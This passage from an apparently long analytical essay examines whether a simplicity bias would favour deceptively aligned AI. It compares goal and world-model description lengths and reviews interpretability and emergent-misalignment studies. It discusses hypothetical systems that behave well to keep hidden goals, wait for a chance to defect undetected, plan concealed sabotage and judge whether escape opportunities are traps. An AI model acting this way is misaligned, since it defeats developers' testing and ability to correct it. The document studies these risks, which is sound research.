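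This version of the argument needs only an intelligent predictor, so it doesn't fail for lack of computing power. It does depend on how the predictor weighs such arguments, and training gives some evidence about that. A network that predicted interference by simulators in ordinary text would make worse predictions, and training would correct it. But the oracle predicts interference only at pivotal decisions, which the training data may not include. If it doesn't, the hypotheses with and without interference fit the data equally well, as with the dogmatic prior. Whether a network would change its forecast because it might be in a simulation then depends on its inductive bias, which nobody has measured for arguments of this kind.

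### Hubinger's hope and Belrose's

In a 2023 forum exchange with Hubinger, Belrose saw no reason to think that the prior of neural networks is malign or especially likely to lead to deception, and thought that a preference for simplicity was, if anything, good news for alignment. Hubinger strongly disagreed that such a preference was good news. He replied that essentially all his hope for the inductive biases of networks comes from their being unlike an actual simplicity prior, and he cited Xu's essay as the theoretical reason.

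Belrose answered that "simple" had always meant something closer to low frequency, where the output changes slowly as the input changes, and not short programs. Belrose would be shocked if this bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. So both expect networks to differ from the universal prior and find that reassuring, but they disagree about whether the networks' actual bias favours deception.

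The sampling experiments support what they agree on, since none of them suggests that networks favour functions like the digits of π, and a simulated civilisation would be a far more extreme case. A bias towards low frequency protects less against deception in general. It counts against a system that defects on scattered inputs, but less against one that defects on everything after a certain date, because that system changes its behaviour only once.

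Xu reports that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to networks and expects their implicit prior to generalise catastrophically. But Christiano's reasoning about networks doesn't require hostile universes. He suspects that the network prior suits agents with certain simple goals better than it suits systems that must answer the hard questions people care about. If so, the agents could become more capable while the helpful systems fell behind.

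### Wrong goals without hostile universes

Filan (2021) interviewed Hubinger about the simpler worry that a trained model may itself pursue a goal different from the one its developers used to select it. This requires only that the two goals lead to similar behaviour in training and different behaviour later.

In the comments on *Open question*, the researcher Wei Dai gives human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans mostly pursue things that used to help with this, such as tasty food and friends. Dai suggests that the smallest circuit for leaving descendants in some range of environments would also pursue such subgoals directly, because this takes less computation than deriving them each time. It would then keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped.

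Christiano replies by distinguishing two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon pursues something that normally causes the desired result, as an appetite for food used to lead to more descendants. A downstream daemon wants something else and produces the desired result because doing so helps it get what it wants. Hubinger's deceptively aligned system is a downstream daemon, since it behaves well in order to keep its goal. Cutting out unnecessary reasoning could at most eliminate downstream daemons, because upstream daemons don't reason about whether to cooperate.

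Christiano considers upstream daemons much more likely and much easier to deal with, because developers can test a system in a wider range of situations and retrain it when its goal leads to bad results. A downstream daemon would look for the first chance to defect undetected, so such tests might never reveal it. He says that people who worry about daemons usually expect them to begin upstream and become downstream as they grow more capable. Dai is less confident about testing, because a test that finds a problem doesn't show how to fix it, and a less careful project might take the lead in the meantime.

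## The size of a goal's description next to that of a world model

The simplicity argument depends on some goals having shorter descriptions than others. But a capable agent also needs a great deal of knowledge, and any goal's description is very short compared with a description of that knowledge.

### Two terms

Let W be an agent's world model together with its planning procedure, and let G be its goal. The length of the agent's description is then roughly

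K(agent) ≈ K(W) + K(G | W),

where K(G | W) is the length of the shortest program that prints G when it can read W. A programmer can always describe an agent this way, by writing a program for W, a program that builds G out of W, and a few instructions to join them. The sum is therefore an upper limit, give or take those instructions. The true length is smaller if some other program produces the same behaviour more briefly.

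Hubinger's fourth premise is that rival systems share the world model W and differ only in the second term, the length of the goal's description. That term is small because a program that can read W can specify a concept such as honesty by its location in W, without defining it.

### How much a network stores

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on controlled sets of facts and found that the models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with 8-bit parameters.

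Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a trained model that encodes them in fewer bits must have memorised part of them. The reduction levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The figure also depends on the task, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels.

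Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They showed each model every fact up to 40,000 times and found that, for sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. If that trend continued, large models could hold much more than earlier estimates suggest. But Basareh and colleagues count the table of vectors for individual entities separately, and this table grows with the number of entities. In any case, a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store at most 16 trillion bits.

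At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the same model would store 2 to 3.6 trillion bits. K(W) could be lower, because the network may store some things redundantly or leave capacity unused. It probably isn't lower by a very large factor if the agent has to know many unrelated facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Across 93 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although the model size needed for a given level of reasoning has been shrinking. A trillion bits is a convenient round figure for K(W).

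### Pointing at a concept

Carlsmith first estimates how much of a model a whole concept could take up. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its capacity for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 of them, they average at most a million parameters each. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is 3.6 million bits. But a deceptive system wouldn't save these bits by having a different goal, because it must still represent what its developers want in order to imitate it.

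The remaining bits make the system pursue one of the concepts it already has. Carlsmith imagines a world model with 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion. A 50-bit number can pick out any of them. If each bit takes one parameter, a deceptive system could save at most about 50 parameters on a goal of average length, or one twenty-billionth of the model. A goal that combines twenty such concepts would take about 1,000 bits, plus the bits needed for the rules that combine them. So K(G | W) is plausibly between tens and thousands of bits.

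Carlsmith also asks why it should take more bits to point at a complicated concept than at a simple one. Suppose the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list, with "pleasure" at position 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese appreciation of imperfect beauty, at position 125,355. Writing these positions takes 4 and 17 bits respectively. But nobody knows whether networks store concepts in anything like a list, or whether simple concepts would come first.

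The simplicity argument doesn't need that assumption. Whatever determines the positions, a deceptive system can have any suitable long-term goal, including one near the top of the list, while an aligned system needs the intended one. If the intended goal is at position 12,634 and some suitable goal is among the first 100, the deceptive system's goal takes about 7 fewer bits to specify. Carlsmith adds that the concepts used most in training may be the easiest to turn into goals, and the intended goal is likely to be one of them.

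A useful change to a model can take few bits to describe if the model is already available. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) froze a language model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 new 16-bit numbers, a total of 208 bits. Fixed random matrices, which a short program could regenerate, spread the effect of these numbers across the network. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. The training changed a skill, not a goal, and the model probably had most of that skill beforehand, but the result makes a goal description of a few hundred bits easier to believe.

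### Differences and ratios

In the discussion of Christiano's question about minimal circuits, a commenter named Eli compares a human with an imagined creature that has a similar brain but cares only about leaving descendants. Eli doubts that the encoding of goals accounts for much of the size of either, and suggests it explains almost none of the difference between them.

Under a strict universal prior, this doesn't make the goal unimportant. Suppose that two agents share a W of S bits, and that their goals take a further a and b bits. The odds between them are

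2^(−(S + a)) / 2^(−(S + b)) = 2^(b − a).

The length of the shared part, S, cancels out when two goals are compared. If goal A's description is 20 bits shorter than goal B's, A is about a million times as probable, whether S is a thousand bits or a trillion. A saving of 50 bits, which Carlsmith describes as one twenty-billionth of the model, would give odds of about 10^15 to one.

For this to work, the rest of the two descriptions must be almost exactly the same length. If the agents' trillion-bit world models differ in length by one part in a billion, that is 1,000 bits, and the 20 bits no longer determine which description is shorter. A change of reference machine can also reverse a 20-bit gap.

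Performance in training has to match just as closely. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues mention a recent model that trained on 15 trillion tokens. If one agent's loss were a billionth of a bit higher than its rival's on each token, its total loss would be 15,000 bits higher. A Bayesian learner would then prefer the rival by 2^15,000 to one before considering the length of their goals. So even under the universal prior, a slightly shorter goal determines which agent is preferred only when their average losses per token agree to about twelve decimal places.

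### Two goals under the weight-norm measure

The odds are different if training favours small weights rather than short programs. By Musat's theorem, the smallest sum of squared weights for a function approaches K / log2 K, measured in units of the weights' precision. The following figures are rough calculations from this formula and do not appear in Musat's paper.

1. For K = 10^12 bits, log2 K is about 39.9, so the formula gives about 25 billion non-zero weights.
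2. The formula's slope at that point is about 0.024 weights per bit. A goal that takes 20 more bits therefore adds about half a weight.
3. Musat's actual construction needs about 54 billion non-zero weights to store a program of this length, and several billion more to read it.

The formula and the construction differ by about 29 billion weights, about 60 billion times the half-weight difference between the two goals. The theorem concerns only the limit, so it can't rank two goals this close together. The gap might be nearly equal for two agents that share almost everything, but that would need a separate proof.

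Half a weight can matter despite being small, because Musat's penalty grows with the size of the task. For a total description of a trillion bits, each unit of squared weight should count for about 40 bits. Half a weight then counts for about 19 bits, nearly the whole original difference. If the formula were exact, a well-tuned penalty would rank the two goals almost as the universal prior does.

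### When other effects are larger

Whether a difference of 20 or 50 bits matters depends on how shortness helps a goal. If it helps by freeing parameters for other work, as Carlsmith suggests, the difference should be measured as a fraction of the whole model. Fifty parameters hold between 100 and 180 bits. Li estimates that the founding year of an institution takes about 9 bits, so the freed parameters could store perhaps 11 to 20 such dates. Storing them would hardly increase the reward of a model with a trillion parameters, and if the model has spare capacity anyway, freeing parameters doesn't help at all.

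Noise can also weaken a preference that comes from a penalty on the weights. In the Langevin model of training, odds of a million to one for one goal over another at a temperature of 1 fall to two to one at a temperature of 20, even if training runs long enough to reach equilibrium between the two.

The extra reasoning that scheming requires may also make a system slightly worse at its training tasks. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to work out whether an apparent opportunity to escape is real or a trap set by its developers, and that it must also plan and conceal any sabotage it attempts in the meantime.

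He then tries to compare these disadvantages with the benefit of a simpler goal. If a network with 1,000 layers performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps for each input, and deciding to play along takes ten steps, that decision uses about 0.1% of the computation available for earning reward. For the more complicated goal, he uses his high estimate of a million parameters, which is 0.0001% of a trillion. He guesses that the extra reasoning is the larger disadvantage.

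The percentages can't be compared directly, since nobody has measured how much reward a model loses when it gives up 0.1% of its steps or 0.0001% of its parameters. Carlsmith calls the estimate initial and hazy, and notes that a model might do the reasoning in parallel with its task or remember the conclusion. Models that reason in text can do both. He adds in a footnote that once a system has stored the conclusion "do well in training", gradient descent might keep it and discard the goal that led to it.

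Carlsmith thinks both effects could easily be lost in noise. They matter only if training optimises hard enough to respond to differences this small, and he thinks the length of the scratchpad or when engineers stop training could easily matter more. He therefore stays close to his prior opinion about how likely scheming is.

Carlsmith also considers, with little confidence, whether caring about a task makes a system better at it. He imagines one person who stacks bricks for a million years because he loves stacking bricks, and another who does it for a payment at the end that he will spend on paperclips. Carlsmith would bet that the first is better at it, since he might develop tastes and habits suited to bricks. If AI systems are similar, changing the goal also changes the skills around it, and the two agents no longer share the same W.

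### Whether a goal can be swapped

The two-term formula works best for an agent that stores its goal separately, so that someone could replace the goal without changing anything else. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such an agent. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient. The agent would have to keep knowledge that is useless for its current goal in case it is useful for another, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for the current goal. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from reusable parts.

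If Millidge is right, each goal comes with its own world model and planner. We would then have to compare K(W_A) + K(A | W_A) with K(W_B) + K(B | W_B), and the first terms could differ far more than the second terms. Systems that must handle many tasks are a partial exception. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that one can recover a model of the environment from the behaviour of an agent that performs well enough across many goals. Such an agent needs broad knowledge that doesn't depend on any one goal. But it receives its goals as inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that training would also give it a fixed goal of its own.

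Belrose and Pope also doubt that there is a goal to measure. On their view, goal reductionism, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people describe some of the resulting patterns as goals. They borrow the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies and also at small black dots, which in its environment are usually flies. Belrose and Pope deny that there is a precise fact about which of the two the frog aims at. On this view, someone who asks whether "flies" or "black dots" has the shorter description is comparing two descriptions of the same frog.

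Even an explicit objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a malpractice lawsuit. They think it would probably find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever without operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, however many plans it considers. We couldn't predict this behaviour from the number of bits it takes to describe the goal "minimise lawsuits".

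Carlsmith replies in the comments on the essay that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. When he buys a ticket to New York, for example, he does so because he wants to go there, and he has a representation of that goal and of how the ticket serves it. He thinks that if AI systems plan as strategically as people do, their goals are real enough for the question of scheming to arise. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a weak sense.

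The reply is a better argument for the existence of goals than for the formula. A person who wants to go to New York can switch to Boston and keep nearly everything else the same, because going to either city is a means to other aims. But the simplicity argument is about what someone ultimately cares about, and replacing that might change far more of what they notice and know.

### What researchers find inside models

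Recent work has found something close to a replaceable goal inside language models, but the goal's contents come from the prompt. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model as it wrote programs with several subtasks. They identified 122 attention heads (components that fetch information from other positions in the text) whose outputs represent the next subtask. When they copied these outputs from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases.

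The model doesn't hold on to this representation as it writes. It seems to reread the instructions often, compare them with what it has written, and work out what remains. When the researchers made a larger set of 250 heads read a different task description, the model switched to that description's next subtask about 94% of the time. Blocking the original 122 heads from reading the task had little effect, because other heads took over.

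So a goal in the prompt can be easy to swap and need no bits of its own in the weights. The weights contain the machinery for following a written goal. Hubinger's deceptive system must have a goal that persists whatever the prompt contains, and these experiments didn't test for one.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 20 billion parameters on navigating mazes to a goal square. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could recover a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal. After the model had reasoned in text, its activity contained less information about the map and more about the next move.

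The model also tended to move toward keys, even when the stated goal gave it no reason to. Some mazes contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Describing this agent as a planner plus "reach the goal square" leaves out that tendency.

Evidence about lasting dispositions comes mostly from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls much of this behaviour. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made misaligned models more aligned. The direction looks like a short pointer to something the model already represents.

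*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found a small set of such directions in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Injecting them into the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, blocking them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it did not cleanly separate the disposition from the skill.

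It's also unclear how stable these structures are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) fine-tuned another model of the same size on financial advice in three successive rounds. It found that shifts into and out of misalignment depended on minor properties of the data, and it found limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

How far a learned disposition spreads also depends on which layers are trained. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned only three layers at a time. When they trained the bottom three, bad behaviour outside the training domain rose with bad behaviour inside it at a slope of 0.63 on their scale, compared with 0.37 when they trained the top three. Training only the later layers could teach a model the behaviour in its own domain without the unsafe spread. A goal's description is the same length whichever layers engineers train, so its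 length can't explain this difference.
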